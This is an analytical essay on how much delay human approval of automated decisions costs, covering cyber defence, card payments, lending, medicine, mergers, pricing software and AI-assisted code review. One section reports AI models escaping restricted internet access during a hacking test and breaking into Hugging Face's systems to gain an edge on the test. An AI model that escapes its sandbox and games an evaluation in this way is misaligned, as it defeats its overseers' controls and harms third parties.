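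Under the contract exception, it is unclear whether automation counts as necessary if an employee could have done the work. It clearly does for a card payment, because nobody could review it in time. The case is less clear for an online order that sits in a warehouse until evening, because the shop could hire reviewers but would rather save the wages. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 so that a firm could rely on this exception even when a person could have made the decision. Under that wording, a firm could automate just to save money, although the customer could still ask for a review afterwards.

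The value of that review depends on what the customer has lost by the time it happens. If a card is blocked at a railway station and the customer misses the last train, a reviewer who unblocks the card the next morning can't undo that. If a bank freezes an account containing €3,000 and a person releases it the same day, the customer may suffer only a brief inconvenience, but after three weeks they may have missed a rent payment. A right to human review is therefore much more useful with a time limit. Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't set one, although the regulation's general rules give firms a month to answer most requests.

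The reviewer also needs enough information to judge the payment. European data protection authorities say that human involvement must be meaningful, and that the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision. A reviewer who sees only a score of 97 out of 100 will probably confirm the refusal. With the customer's explanation, the hotel booking and a record of earlier trips, the same reviewer could see within a few minutes that the payment was legitimate.

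## Cyber defence

When a company finds an intruder in its computers, the intruder can keep working while the staff decide what to do, whereas a thief has to wait while a bank holds a suspicious transfer.

### The intrusion at Capita

On 22 March 2023, an employee of Capita, a British company that administers pensions and runs other services for clients, accidentally downloaded a malicious file. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), investigated what followed and fined Capita £14 million. The ICO's timeline is valuable because most published figures on intrusions come from firms that sell protection against them.

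Capita's security software raised a high-priority alert within ten minutes and took some action automatically, according to the ICO's *Capita fined £14m for data breach affecting over 6m people* (2025). But Capita took about another 58 hours to disconnect the infected computer from its network, although its target was one hour.

The intruder used that time to gain more powerful accounts and reach other computers, which security staff call *lateral movement*. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, the intruder had a domain administrator account, which can change settings and permissions across much of a network, within four hours of the download. After about 29 hours, Capita's software detected a program called Qakbot extracting saved passwords from web browsers, The Record reports.

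The intruder no longer needed the first computer by the time Capita isolated it. On 29 and 30 March, the intruder copied nearly a terabyte of data, including personal information about 6.6 million people. The next day the intruder released ransomware, which typically encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment. The intruder also reset every user's password, which locked out Capita's staff.

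A person could have responded in time. According to a summary of the ICO's findings by the law firm Ropes & Gray, isolating the computer within four hours would probably have prevented the later harm, but Capita often had only one security analyst on a shift. The ICO found that the team had fallen well short of its response targets for at least six months. Despite at least three earlier warnings, Capita had also failed to separate its administrator accounts into tiers, which made it easier for the intruder to spread.

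### What software does without asking

Defenders respond to an intrusion in four steps, and software acts alone in some of them more than others.

The first is detection, in which a program called a sensor runs on each computer and watches for suspicious files and behaviour. If the sensor recognises a malicious program, it can usually block that program at once without human approval. If the evidence is weaker, it raises an alert.

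The next step is triage, in which the defender works out which alerts matter. Software can merge duplicates, add background information and rank the results. Ghanem would let it do this without approval, because a badly ranked alert doesn't change anything on the network. An analyst then usually investigates the serious alerts.

Containment stops the intruder from doing more damage, for instance by isolating a computer or disabling a stolen account. Companies' practices vary most at this step. Many products can isolate a computer automatically, but a company may require an analyst to approve the action, or may never have switched the feature on.

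People still make most of the decisions in recovery, the final step. They rebuild computers, decide which backup predates the intrusion, and choose which services to restore first. These decisions can take days, and late containment makes them harder. *M-Trends 2026*, the annual report of Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, reports that ransomware groups now often delete backups as well as encrypting files (Kutscher, 2026).

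### How fast intruders move

How long a defender has to contain an intrusion depends largely on the *breakout time*, the time an intruder takes to move from the first compromised computer to another. Before breakout, the defender can end the intrusion by isolating one computer, but afterwards the defender has to find every other computer the intruder has reached.

The security company CrowdStrike (2026) reports that criminals took an average of 29 minutes to break out in 2025. It calls this a 65% increase in speed, which implies an average of about 48 minutes in 2024. The fastest breakout took 27 seconds, and in another intrusion criminals began stealing data within four minutes of first access.

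CrowdStrike sells products that respond quickly to intrusions, so it benefits when customers worry about speed. The average also covers only criminals, not government spies, and presumably leaves out intruders whom defenders removed before they could spread. If defenders got better at catching the slowest intruders, the average would fall without any intruder working faster.

Criminals increasingly specialise, with one group breaking in and another carrying out the theft or extortion. Mandiant, which sells security services, measured the time between the break-in and the hand-off to the second group. The median fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, according to Kutscher. The first group now often installs the second group's software during the break-in, so the second group can start at once. It may not do so, however, and the 22-second figure does not measure how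 quickly a typical attack does damage.

Other intruders take far longer. Mandiant's median *dwell time*, the time an intruder spends in a network before anyone detects it, rose from 11 days in 2024 to 14 in 2025. The median for espionage was 122 days. Mandiant attributes much of the overall rise to spies and to North Koreans who get remote IT jobs under false identities. If a company takes 14 days to notice an intruder, a ten-minute approval adds only 0.05% to the delay. But companies probably call Mandiant mainly about intrusions they failed to stop early, so this median is a poor guide to the ones defenders catch within minutes.

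There is little independent data on how fast a typical attack is. Most of the attacks that Li and colleagues reconstructed were over within four hours. That is slower than CrowdStrike's average suggests, but it measures the whole attack, not just the first move. The ICO's timeline is detailed but covers a single case. The evidence suggests that some intruders move too fast for human approval, and that many others succeed because nobody sees the alert or acts on it.

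### When a ten-minute approval comes too late

CrowdStrike's average gives a rough idea of what an approval loop would cost. Suppose breakout times follow an exponential distribution, which means that an intruder who has not yet broken out is equally likely to do so in each coming minute. The share of intruders who break out within *t* minutes is then

1 − e^(−t/29)

A ten-minute approval would come too late in about 29% of intrusions. If detection also took ten minutes, as it did at Capita, the total delay of 20 minutes would be too long in 50% of them. Capita's one-hour target would be too slow for 87%, while software that detected and isolated a computer within a minute would be too slow for about 3%.

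The exponential distribution is an assumption, because CrowdStrike's announcement gives only the average and fastest breakout times. It probably overstates the number of extremely fast breakouts, since it implies that about 15 in every 1,000 would take less than 27 seconds, and CrowdStrike has never observed one that fast.

The true share could be well above or below 29%. A lognormal distribution often suits data with many short times and a few very long ones. Under a lognormal distribution with the same 29-minute average, a ten-minute approval would be too late in about 36% of intrusions if the median were 15 minutes, but only about 5% if it were 25 minutes. CrowdStrike could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing the median and the share of intruders who broke out within ten minutes.

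### Comparing actions by how easily they can be undone

A defender also has to consider the harm from acting on a false alarm. Suppose that breakout costs a company $1 million, that each action below would prevent it, and that approval takes ten minutes but always identifies false alarms. Using the 29% estimate, waiting costs $290,000 on average if the intruder is real. If *p* is the probability of a real intrusion and *C* is the cost of acting wrongly, acting at once is better when

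p × $290,000 > (1 − p) × C

The costs in this table are invented:

| Action | Cost if the alarm is false | How to undo it | Act at once if the chance of a real intrusion is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit a computer's network traffic | $5 | The limit expires automatically | 0.002% |
| Isolate an employee's laptop | $50 | Reconnect it | 0.02% |
| Disable an executive's account | $5,000 | Restore it, though a missed deadline may be lost | 1.7% |
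| Shut down a plant | $2 million | Restart it over several days | 87% |

The very low thresholds need some caution. If a company isolated every laptop with a 0.02% chance of infection, almost all of the isolated laptops would be uninfected, and angry employees might get the system switched off.

An action can be easy to undo technically but still have lasting consequences. An administrator can restore the executive's account in seconds, but if the executive had to sign a contract by noon, restoring it at one o'clock doesn't bring back the deal. Even a few minutes without access could matter for a hospital doctor who needs a patient's records.

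Shutting down a plant is different because both stopping it and leaving it running can be dangerous. An intruder who controls industrial equipment might injure someone, but an abrupt shutdown might damage the equipment or cut off electricity to people who need it. A company should work out in advance which parts of the plant it can safely disconnect from the office network while the machinery keeps running. Its software can then disconnect those parts while engineers decide what else to do.

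### Limits that people approve in advance

Ghanem's "action envelope" turns this reasoning into a rule by listing the actions that software may take immediately. Any other action needs a person's approval, and if there is no time to get it, the software must not take that action.

Ghanem considers five properties of each action: how much harm a mistake would do, how easily someone can undo it, whether a person has time to review the action, whether an independent check exists, and whether an attacker can manipulate the information behind it. He gives the most weight to reversibility, because a mistake that can be undone does some harm but need not be a disaster.

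Under his rule, software may block a suspicious source of traffic at once if the block expires automatically. It may isolate an important server only if the company has a tested, automatic way to restore it. Otherwise a person must approve the isolation. If an industrial control system behaves strangely, the software should only report it and leave the decision to a person, because an attacker may have distorted what the software treats as normal.

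Attackers can also exploit automatic containment. If an intruder made 500 of a supermarket's tills look infected, the defence software might disconnect them all, causing the disruption the intruder wanted. Ghanem therefore limits how often the software may use some actions. The supermarket might let it isolate five tills in an hour and require a person's approval for any more. The European trading rule that stops an algorithm after a preset number of repetitions works in much the same way.

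Ghanem's proposal leaves each company to decide what counts as low or high harm, so two companies could follow his rule and give their software very different powers. He designed the rule for software security and says that physical systems, where mistakes are often irreversible, need separate treatment. He presents no experiment showing that companies that follow the rule suffer less damage.

The limits reserve analysts' time for decisions where a mistake would do serious damage, but they don't remove the need for staff. Actions outside the limits go into a queue, and at a company with one overworked analyst, an urgent request could wait there for days.

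### The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

Automatic defence can also fail because its supplier makes a mistake. On 19 July 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines, banks, media companies and healthcare, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CrowdStrike Shares How a Rapid Response Content Update Caused Global Outage* (2024).

CrowdStrike occasionally releases new versions of its sensor software. Between releases, it sends the sensor small files, called Rapid Response Content, that describe suspicious behaviour to look for. These files let the company respond to new attack techniques without changing the sensor's code.

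The fault began with a mismatch in the sensor version that CrowdStrike released in February 2024. A new type of detection rule was defined to use 21 pieces of information, but the sensor supplied only 20, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024). The company's tests did not reveal the mismatch because the rules they used accepted any value for the 21st item, so the sensor never had to read it. The first few rules that CrowdStrike sent to customers also accepted any value for that item.

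One of the two rules CrowdStrike sent on 19 July did require a particular value for the 21st item. The company's checking program approved the file because it had also been written to expect 21 items. When a customer's sensor tried to read the missing item, it read memory beyond the end of the list. The relevant part of the sensor ran in the kernel, the core of the operating system, so the error crashed the whole computer.

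The update reached so many computers because CrowdStrike had no staged release for this kind of file, called Rapid Response Content. It tested new versions of the sensor on its own computers first, then sent them to early adopters and finally to everyone else. Customers could also stay one or two versions behind. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that none of these precautions applied to Rapid Response Content. A customer that had put off installing the latest sensor could still receive the faulty file within minutes.

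CrowdStrike sent the update at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27. On average, it crashed about 109,000 computers for each of those 78 minutes. Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet received it, but many of those that had already crashed had to be fixed by hand. About 99% of Windows sensors were back online by 29 July, ten days later.

Afterwards, CrowdStrike began to release these files in stages, first to a small "canary" group and then to larger groups. It waits at each stage to check for crashes or a surge of false alarms. Customers can choose when and where to install the files. The company also made its sensor check the length of the list before reading from it.

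If the first group had contained 10,000 computers and CrowdStrike had waited 15 minutes before going further, the fault would have crashed about one-thousandth as many computers, and the remaining customers would have received the new rule 15 minutes later. That delay would have done little harm, because CrowdStrike sent the update as part of its regular operations, to gather information about possible new techniques. As with Knight Capital's faulty installation, the release lacked a check that there was time to make.

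An update against an attack that was already spreading would be more urgent. If 1,000 customers were being infected each minute, a 15-minute wait could expose 15,000 of them, and CrowdStrike might reasonably shorten the wait. Even then, sending the file to only a few thousand computers for the first minute would reveal a fault that crashed them all. Software can count the crashes and stop the release within limits that people have set, so no person has to approve each stage.

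### Making the intruder wait

Defenders can sometimes create time for human approval by slowing the intruder. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, points out that a company controls its own network and can delay dangerous activities until a person approves them. His examples include encrypting files, transferring large amounts of data and deleting the part of a disk that a computer needs to start up. Locking an account after too many wrong passwords is a familiar form of this kind of delay.

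A company could, for instance, hold outgoing data until someone approves it once a computer has sent more than 10 gigabytes in a day to an unfamiliar address. If nobody responded, the data would stay inside the company, so an absent approver would do much less harm than at a bank whose card network answers in its place. An intruder could stay under the limit, but taking a terabyte from one computer would then require at least 100 days, which gives the company many more chances to notice.

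The rule would sometimes make honest employees wait too. It would seriously disrupt a film studio that sends huge files to new clients every day, while a pension administrator might trigger it only a few times a month. An intruder with administrator access might also switch the rule off, so the company has to keep the control somewhere a stolen account can't reach.

### Tactics, operations and strategy

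Lohn also argues that the speed of individual attacks can give a misleading picture of cyber conflict as a whole. He draws on Healey, Jervis and Nandrajog's list of claims about cyber conflict to distinguish tactics from operational and strategic decisions. A tactical action might be scanning a network or isolating a laptop. An operational decision might be whether to disconnect a company's entire network over a weekend so staff can remove an intruder from every computer at once. A strategic decision might be whether a government should retaliate against the country behind an attack.

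Many tactical actions already happen at network speed, and Lohn does not expect AI to make them much faster. Physics limits how quickly data can travel, large AI models are slow by computing standards, and an intruder who works too fast may attract attention. He expects AI to save more time on slower technical work, such as finding and repairing software flaws and writing programs that exploit them.

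Operations and strategy take longer because people have to agree on what they want. Before disconnecting a network, a company may need to consult its lawyers, customers and the managers whose work will stop. Some of them may not know what they would accept until someone asks. Lohn thinks even machines far more capable than people would not remove all of this delay, as long as people wanted to stay in control. Amdahl's law also limits the attacker, whose campaign stays slow if any part of it still takes weeks.

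He adds that the pace of these larger decisions depends mostly on how much people are willing to delegate. A government that fears a rival will gain an advantage by handing such decisions to AI may do the same. This fear could speed up delegation more than any improvement in AI capabilities.

The pressure to delegate is less reliable here than in high-frequency trading. A trading firm can see from its records how many races it has lost, but a government usually can't see whether a person or a machine made a rival's decisions. It might delegate decisions to machines because it wrongly believes a rival has done so, and the rival might then delegate in response. Lohn offers no data on how often this happens and calls his assessments preliminary.

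There are also good reasons to keep a human approver. Lohn notes that AI may misjudge how people will react, which makes it more likely to escalate a conflict by accident. For a company that is only protecting its own network, an attacker's use of AI is a much better reason to isolate laptops faster than to let software decide whether to pay a ransom, since that decision rarely has to be made within minutes.

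### How much AI has sped up attacks

CrowdStrike credits AI with much of the recent acceleration. It reports that attackers who use AI increased their activity by 89% in 2025, but this figure doesn't show how much of that activity they would have carried out anyway or how much time AI saved them. A Russian group used malware that called a language model to gather information and collect documents, and a criminal group used AI-written scripts to steal passwords faster and erase evidence.

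Kutscher is more cautious. Mandiant also found malware that queried language models during an attack, but it does not regard 2025 as the year AI directly caused breaches. It still traces the vast majority of successful intrusions to basic human and organisational failures. Hand-offs between criminal groups became more than 1,300 times faster between 2022 and 2025, which Kutscher attributes to closer cooperation between the groups, not to AI.

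Tests show that AI systems have become more capable attackers, but these tests don't usually measure speed against a working defence. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026) reviews several of them. Britain's AI Security Institute found that models' success at apprentice-level cyber tasks had risen from about 10% to 50% in two years. On the ExploitGym test, the best system turned 157 of 898 known software flaws into working attacks. Newer models have appeared since, so these results are probably out of date.

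AI also helps defenders before an attack begins. In the final of a 2025 competition run by DARPA, the American military's research agency, automated systems searched for flaws in software without human help. They found 54 of 63 flaws the organisers had planted and produced acceptable repairs for 68% of those, at an average cost of about $152 per task, according to Ghanem. They also found 18 real, previously unknown flaws.

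Such repairs can often wait for a human check. Kutscher estimates that attackers now start exploiting a flaw an average of seven days before a repair is available. An hour of review would lengthen that exposure by about 0.6%, while a bad repair could cause an outage. A company might still skip the review during a severe attack, or if it had thousands of repairs to install and few people able to assess them.

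### The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while working on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. According to the two companies' preliminary accounts, summarised by Siddik, the models had restricted internet access and got around the restriction through a previously unknown flaw. They then used stolen credentials and further flaws to enter Hugging Face's systems, where they looked for information that would help them with the test.

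Hugging Face reported that the intruding system took many thousands of separate actions and kept moving its operations among short-lived computing environments. The company used language models to piece together more than 17,000 events from its records, and said this took hours instead of days.

These figures don't show whether only AI can keep up with AI. The number of events alone doesn't give a speed, since 17,000 would average one every five seconds over a day, or one every 36 seconds over a week. Hugging Face saved time analysing its records, which is different from stopping an intruder before the next move. Siddik concludes that the incident does not establish an advantage for either attackers or defenders, because there is no comparable investigation by people alone and no common measure of the two sides' speed.

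Researchers could get better evidence by running the same attack many times on an isolated copy of a network. The software could isolate computers at once in some runs and would have to wait for an analyst's approval in others. Comparing how far the attacker got would show how much damage the wait allowed, and adding false alarms would show how much unnecessary disruption the analyst's review prevented.

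The incident did reveal another source of delay for defenders. Hugging Face said that commercial AI services refused to analyse the attack commands and malicious code it had found, because their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Its staff switched to GLM 5.2, a model they could run on their own computers. Siddik suggests that AI companies could give investigators independently verified credentials that expire and can be revoked. If a company obtained these before an intrusion, its analysts would not have to prove their identity during the attack.

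## Sectors where waiting costs little, and why humans may be removed there too

Even during a cyberattack, a company can usually take a few hours to decide whether to pay a ransom. Lenders, doctors and companies making acquisitions often have days or weeks. Some firms have still cut back human review of slow decisions, because reviewers cost money, computers produce more work than people can check, or the computer is right more often than the reviewer.

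### Loans

A homeowner who refinances a $300,000 mortgage at 6% instead of 7% saves about $3,000 a year, so each day of delay costs about $8. An hour of review by an underwriter, the employee who decides whether the lender should take the risk, might cost $50. If the review also delays the loan by a day, the total cost is $58. A default might cost the lender $60,000, so the review is worthwhile if it prevents one default per thousand loans.

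The borrower bears the $8, and the lender loses business only if the borrower goes to a faster rival, as some may have done. Fuster, Plosser and colleagues (2018), in *The Role of Technology in Mortgage Lending*, found that technology-based lenders processed American mortgage applications about 20% faster than other lenders. The technology-based lenders' share of the market rose from 2% in 2010 to 8% in 2016. Their faster processing saved about ten days, according to Crowdfund Insider's *New York Federal Reserve*. That would be worth only about $80 to the homeowner above, so speed probably explains just part of the growth.

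Those ten days also can't have come mainly from skipping an hour of an underwriter's work. If ten days is 20% of the total, the average application took about 50 days, and most of that time probably went on collecting documents, valuing the house and waiting in queues. Queues matter most when interest rates fall and many homeowners apply at once, because lenders can't train new underwriters quickly. Fuster and colleagues found that the technology-based lenders expanded more readily when demand jumped, and that their faster processing did not lead to more defaults.

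Accuracy is a better argument than speed for replacing the underwriter. In *Rise of the Machines*, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025) compared human underwriters with an algorithm, using a sample of 140,000 randomly assigned car loan applications. They found that the algorithm's loans earned 10.2% more profit and had a 6.8% lower default rate. Those loans also carried higher interest rates.

Human underwriters did about as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans but much worse on risky and complicated ones. This weakens the case for letting software handle the easy applications and referring the hard ones to a person, as some lenders do. The gap was also wider where underwriters' interests were more likely to conflict with the lender's. For instance, an underwriter who wants to keep a car dealer happy might approve a borrower who just misses the lender's standard.

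In an older opinion article, *Can Loan Officers Outperform Computers*, Wang defended the human underwriter. He argued that tests can make an algorithm look better than it is if its designers tune it with repayment data that nobody had when the loans were made. This objection largely doesn't apply to the car-loan experiment, because the algorithm had to decide before anyone knew who would repay. But Wang also thought lenders would do best by using loan officers and models together. The experiment compared people with an algorithm, so it did not test whether an algorithm does better when a person checks its decisions.

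### Diagnosis and treatment

The harm from a day's delay in medical treatment depends on the illness. A stroke patient can suffer permanent damage within minutes, while most cancers develop much more slowly. *Mortality due to cancer treatment delay* (Hanna et al., 2020) combined 34 studies and found that each four-week delay in surgery was associated with a 6% to 8% higher risk of death.

At the higher figure, one extra day would raise a patient's risk of death from 10% to about 10.03%, or one more death for every 3,600 patients. A second doctor's review that took a day would have to prevent more than one death in 3,600 to be worth the wait. This is a rough estimate, because the studies observed patients instead of assigning delays at random, and the risk may not rise evenly from day to day. Often the review would cause no delay. If the patient has to wait three weeks for an operating theatre,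 the second doctor can check the diagnosis in the meantime.

Few patients would change hospitals to save a day, so rival hospitals can rarely exploit a delay that short. Competition is even weaker when an insurer has to approve a treatment first, because a sick patient usually can't switch insurers. Waiting puts the patient at risk and lets the insurer keep its money for longer.

Since January 2026, American federal rules have required many publicly funded health plans to decide urgent requests to approve care within 72 hours and ordinary ones within seven days, which is enough time for a doctor to read the file. The insurer's reason to automate is to save on doctors' wages. If a doctor earns $100 an hour and needs ten minutes for each request, reviewing a million requests costs about $17 million.

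### Mergers

Microsoft agreed to buy the games company Activision Blizzard for $68.7 billion in January 2022 and completed the purchase 21 months later, after regulators in several countries had examined it. At 5% interest, a day's delay in paying that sum is worth about $9.4 million. Most of this isn't a joint loss, because Microsoft kept the money while Activision's shareholders waited for it. The joint loss comes from delaying whatever the companies could do better together.

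Even if the whole $9.4 million were a loss, an extra day of review before signing would pay for itself if it had a 1.4% chance of saving Microsoft from overpaying by 1%. Wages would add little to the cost, since a thousand hours of lawyers' time at $500 an hour comes to $500,000, less than a thousandth of that 1%.

Until two companies sign a merger agreement, a rival can exploit delay by making a higher offer. Once they sign, the contract usually gives the buyer some protection. American companies planning a large merger must also normally notify the government and then wait 30 days before completing it, so a buyer whose software approved the deal in a second would gain almost nothing.

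### Online shops that change prices every hour

Retail pricing falls between these cases and the fast markets. Shops often set their pricing software to run once a day or once an hour, according to Brookings' *Are online prices higher because of pricing algorithms*. A person could approve a price in that time, but a shop can still profit from being faster than its rivals.

Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, recorded the prices of allergy drugs at five large American online retailers every hour from April 2018 to October 2019. Two of the retailers changed prices at all hours, one only in the early morning, and two mainly just after midnight on Sunday.

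The fast retailers reacted to the slow ones. When one of the weekly retailers changed the price of a product, the fastest retailer changed its own price 13% more often over the next three days than it otherwise would have, and the second-fastest did so 34% more often. The fast retailers were also cheaper. For identical products, the daily retailer charged about 10% more than the fastest one, and the weekly retailers charged 28% and 33% more. Other differences between the retailers, such as how much their customers care about price, may explain part of this gap.

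An invented example shows how Brown and MacKay think speed affects prices. Two shops each pay $16 per packet of tablets, and each sells 40 packets a day when their prices are equal. Every dollar of difference in price moves ten sales a day to the cheaper shop. If both shops set their prices at the same moment once a week, each ends up charging $20 and makes a profit of $160 a day.

Now one shop starts to change its price every hour. Whatever the slow shop charges, the fast one can respond with its own most profitable price, which is $10 plus half the slow shop's price. The slow shop now has less to gain from a low price, because the fast shop will lower its own in response. It also has less to fear from a high one, because the fast shop will raise its price too. The slow shop does best at $22, and the fast shop responds with $21:

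| | Price | Packets sold per day | Profit per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each shop, if both are slow | $20 | 40 | $160 |
| Slow shop, if the other is fast | $22 | 30 | $180 |
| Fast shop | $21 | 50 | $250 |

Both shops gain, and their customers pay $110 more a day. The slow shop earns less than its rival but has no reason to catch up, because if both could respond within the hour, they might go back to earning $160 each. Brown and MacKay find that firms settle on different speeds when they choose how often to change prices. High-frequency traders, by contrast, have to match the fastest firm or stop winning. Brown and MacKay also show that prices can stay high if every firm uses software that responds to its rivals' prices. They estimate that the retailers' pricing technology raised average prices by 5% and profits by 10%.

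The number of price changes is a bigger obstacle to human approval than the delay. The fastest retailer made about 236 changes a day to its allergy drugs alone. At two minutes each, checking them would take one employee a full working day. At the same rate, a shop with 5,000 products would need about 40 people.

People can instead set rules for the software, but they need to consider how those rules will interact with other firms' rules. Brown and MacKay mention two booksellers on Amazon whose programs each priced a book based on the other's price. One charged 0.9983 times its rival's price, and the rival charged 1.270589 times the first seller's. Each round raised the prices by about 27%, until the book cost nearly $24 million. Starting from $100, reaching that price would take about 52 rounds. Either seller could have prevented this by setting a maximum price.

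### When developers doubled their output

Software companies have a similar problem with volume. A colleague normally reviews a developer's change before it joins the main version of a program, and the change can usually wait a day or two for that review. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its developers to use AI to double the number of completed changes per engineer within a year.

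*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 changes by 802 developers at the company between January 2024 and April 2026. Active developers proposed an average of 21.2 changes a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By then the company attributed about 90% of the changes to AI. The changes had also become larger, so developers had not simply split their work into smaller pieces.

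The total number of changes grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, partly because more people were contributing. The number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each had about twice as many changes to handle.

| Share of all changes | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by an AI system | About 19% | About 84% |
| Reviewed with a written human comment | About 39% | About 21% |

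The total number of changes tripled. People reviewed roughly 2.4 times as many as before, but the share that no person reviewed rose from 11% to 32%, so the number of unreviewed changes grew about ninefold. The typical reviewer continued to comment on about three changes a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

The volume also slowed reviews. Changes labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer from first human review to completion than similar changes by the same developers. Late in the period, the company began automatically approving some changes after an AI review. Developers were now producing changes faster than their colleagues could read them, though nobody outside the company had imposed a deadline.

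He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden fall in quality. The share of changes that undid earlier ones fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a repair than with a new feature. But these measures could easily miss a hidden flaw like Knight Capital's faulty code, which went unnoticed for seven years.

How much AI contributed to the extra output is also uncertain, because developers chose when to start using it. A stricter comparison, which allows for changes that affected everyone in the same month, puts the gain at about 1.5 times instead of two. The company did not limit spending on AI tools, so other companies may gain less.

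Review has declined less evenly in public software projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations that work on AI. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of changes with no sign of AI use, the same as in early 2024. The rate for AI-written changes was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, so a few very active people may account for it. Among developers who ran many AI agents at once, the review rate fell below 30%, though it had been only about 50% before such tools were in use.

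### Whether a reviewer makes decisions more accurate

A human check can make decisions worse even if it is instant and free. Suppose software makes 1,000 decisions and gets 100 wrong. If a reviewer corrects 60 of the errors but overturns 80 of the 900 correct decisions, 120 are now wrong. In the break-even test, *p1* would be higher than *p0*, and making the review faster or cheaper could not justify it.

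*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments to test how common this is. On average, people and AI together did significantly worse than the better of the two alone, though the difference was fairly small, at about 0.23 standard deviations. The combinations fell short mainly on decision tasks and did better on creative ones. They also tended to help when the person was better at the task than the AI, according to MIT Sloan, the business school where Malone teaches.

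This is bad news for approval loops, because they involve decisions that the AI may well make better than the human reviewer. But the experiments Vaccaro and colleagues included came out between January 2020 and June 2023, before today's models. With better models, a reviewer's corrections are more likely to do harm, though the models may also explain their reasoning more clearly. People working with AI usually beat people working alone, so a hospital whose doctors now work without AI could still gain by giving it to them. Average scores are also a poor measure of a reviewer whose main job is to catch a rare disaster.

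The newer evidence is more realistic but less direct. The car-loan experiment used real loans but had no group in which people checked the algorithm. At the software company, human review became less common and the simple measures of quality held steady. This could mean that the missing reviews would have caught few errors, or that the AI reviewers caught the same ones. A company could find out by giving a random sample of changes an extra human review and counting the serious faults these reviews find.

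Reviewers may also stop checking carefully, as in the experiments on complacency that Ghanem cites. The time spent on each case can be better evidence of this than approval without comment, because a good change may need no comment. ProPublica, an American investigative news organisation, reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 payment claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A computer had picked out the claims, and the doctors signed the rejections in batches. Cigna disputed the account and said that the process applied only after patients had received treatment. Still, 1.2 seconds is only about five times the average reaction time, so the doctors who formally made the decisions can't have judged the individual cases.

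### What keeps people in place

Since January 2025, California has barred health insurers from relying on AI alone to refuse care as medically unnecessary, so a doctor or another qualified professional has to make that decision. The rule still lets software approve treatment, which makes sense because a wrong refusal can harm a patient much more than a wrong approval usually harms an insurer. But the requirement would not achieve much if the doctor spent only 1.2 seconds on the decision.

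The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but it rarely requires a person to approve each decision. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people who oversee such a system must be able to understand its limits, override its decisions, stop it safely and stay aware of their own tendency to trust it too much. A lender could probably meet these requirements with a well-informed supervisor who does not approve each loan.

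The exception is software that identifies people from a distance, for instance by matching faces on camera footage to a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This rule doesn't apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum if the law treats it as disproportionate.

The EU has also postponed these duties. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026 to stand-alone systems in fields such as credit and employment, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for those systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. No AI system legally counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply, according to slides on the proposed delay from the Council of the EU.

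Even then, the law's coverage will be uneven. The European Commission's *Essential Services* lists software that helps a public authority decide who receives healthcare among its examples of high-risk systems. A private health insurer's software for deciding claims falls outside the insurance category. The rule on credit scoring covers only people, as McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* explains, so it would not protect a company applying for a loan.

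People also keep control of decisions that are hard to reverse. A surgeon can't undo an amputation, and a company that has merged its staff and computers with another's can't easily separate them. When a mistake would be permanent and a day's delay does little harm, a review that finds even a few errors is worth having. The person who approves the decision can also be held responsible, which gives them a reason to check it carefully.

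Disagreements about values do less to protect the approver's role. One of the Commission's examples is software that divides limited hours of home care among elderly people. It could predict who is most likely to fall, but a prediction can't settle whether someone who lives alone should come before someone who is sicker but has family nearby. Once the council has agreed on a priority, however, software can apply it to thousands of cases. People then still set the policy, but they no longer approve each decision.

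Customers may also insist on dealing with a person. In a December 2022 Pew Research Center survey, 60% of Americans said they would be uncomfortable if their doctor relied on AI to diagnose illness and recommend treatment. Attitudes may have changed since, and people who dislike automation may still accept it to save money. But even an uncommon preference can justify keeping a human. If a lender earns $3,000 on a mortgage and 2% of applicants would go elsewhere without a human underwriter, keeping one is worth $60 per application, more than the $50 cost of an hour's review.

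### The sectors compared

The table brings together the fast and slow sectors. The values are rough, and a single sector can contain very different decisions.

| Sector | Time pressure | Value of one decision | Can people undo it? | Where people remain | What removed or kept the approver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-frequency trading | Race decided in microseconds | About £2 per race in London | Rarely | Limits, supervision and trading halts | The race removed the approver |
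| Advertising auctions | Deadline of about 100 milliseconds | Less than one cent | No, but each loss is tiny | Budgets, lists of sites and audits | The deadline and the cost of review |
| Card payments | Network deadline and high volume | The price of a purchase | Often, through a dispute | Fraud rules, disputes and some shops' reviews | The deadline and volume, with no rule requiring approval |
| Bank transfers | Ten seconds for instant euro transfers, longer elsewhere | Up to a household's savings | Rarely, once the money has moved on | Payment holds and calls to customers | Laws that shorten or extend the time for review |
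| Cyber defence | The intruder's pace | A few dollars to millions | Easily for a laptop, with difficulty for a plant | Major actions and recovery | Speed removes approval of small actions, and the risk of harm keeps it for large ones |
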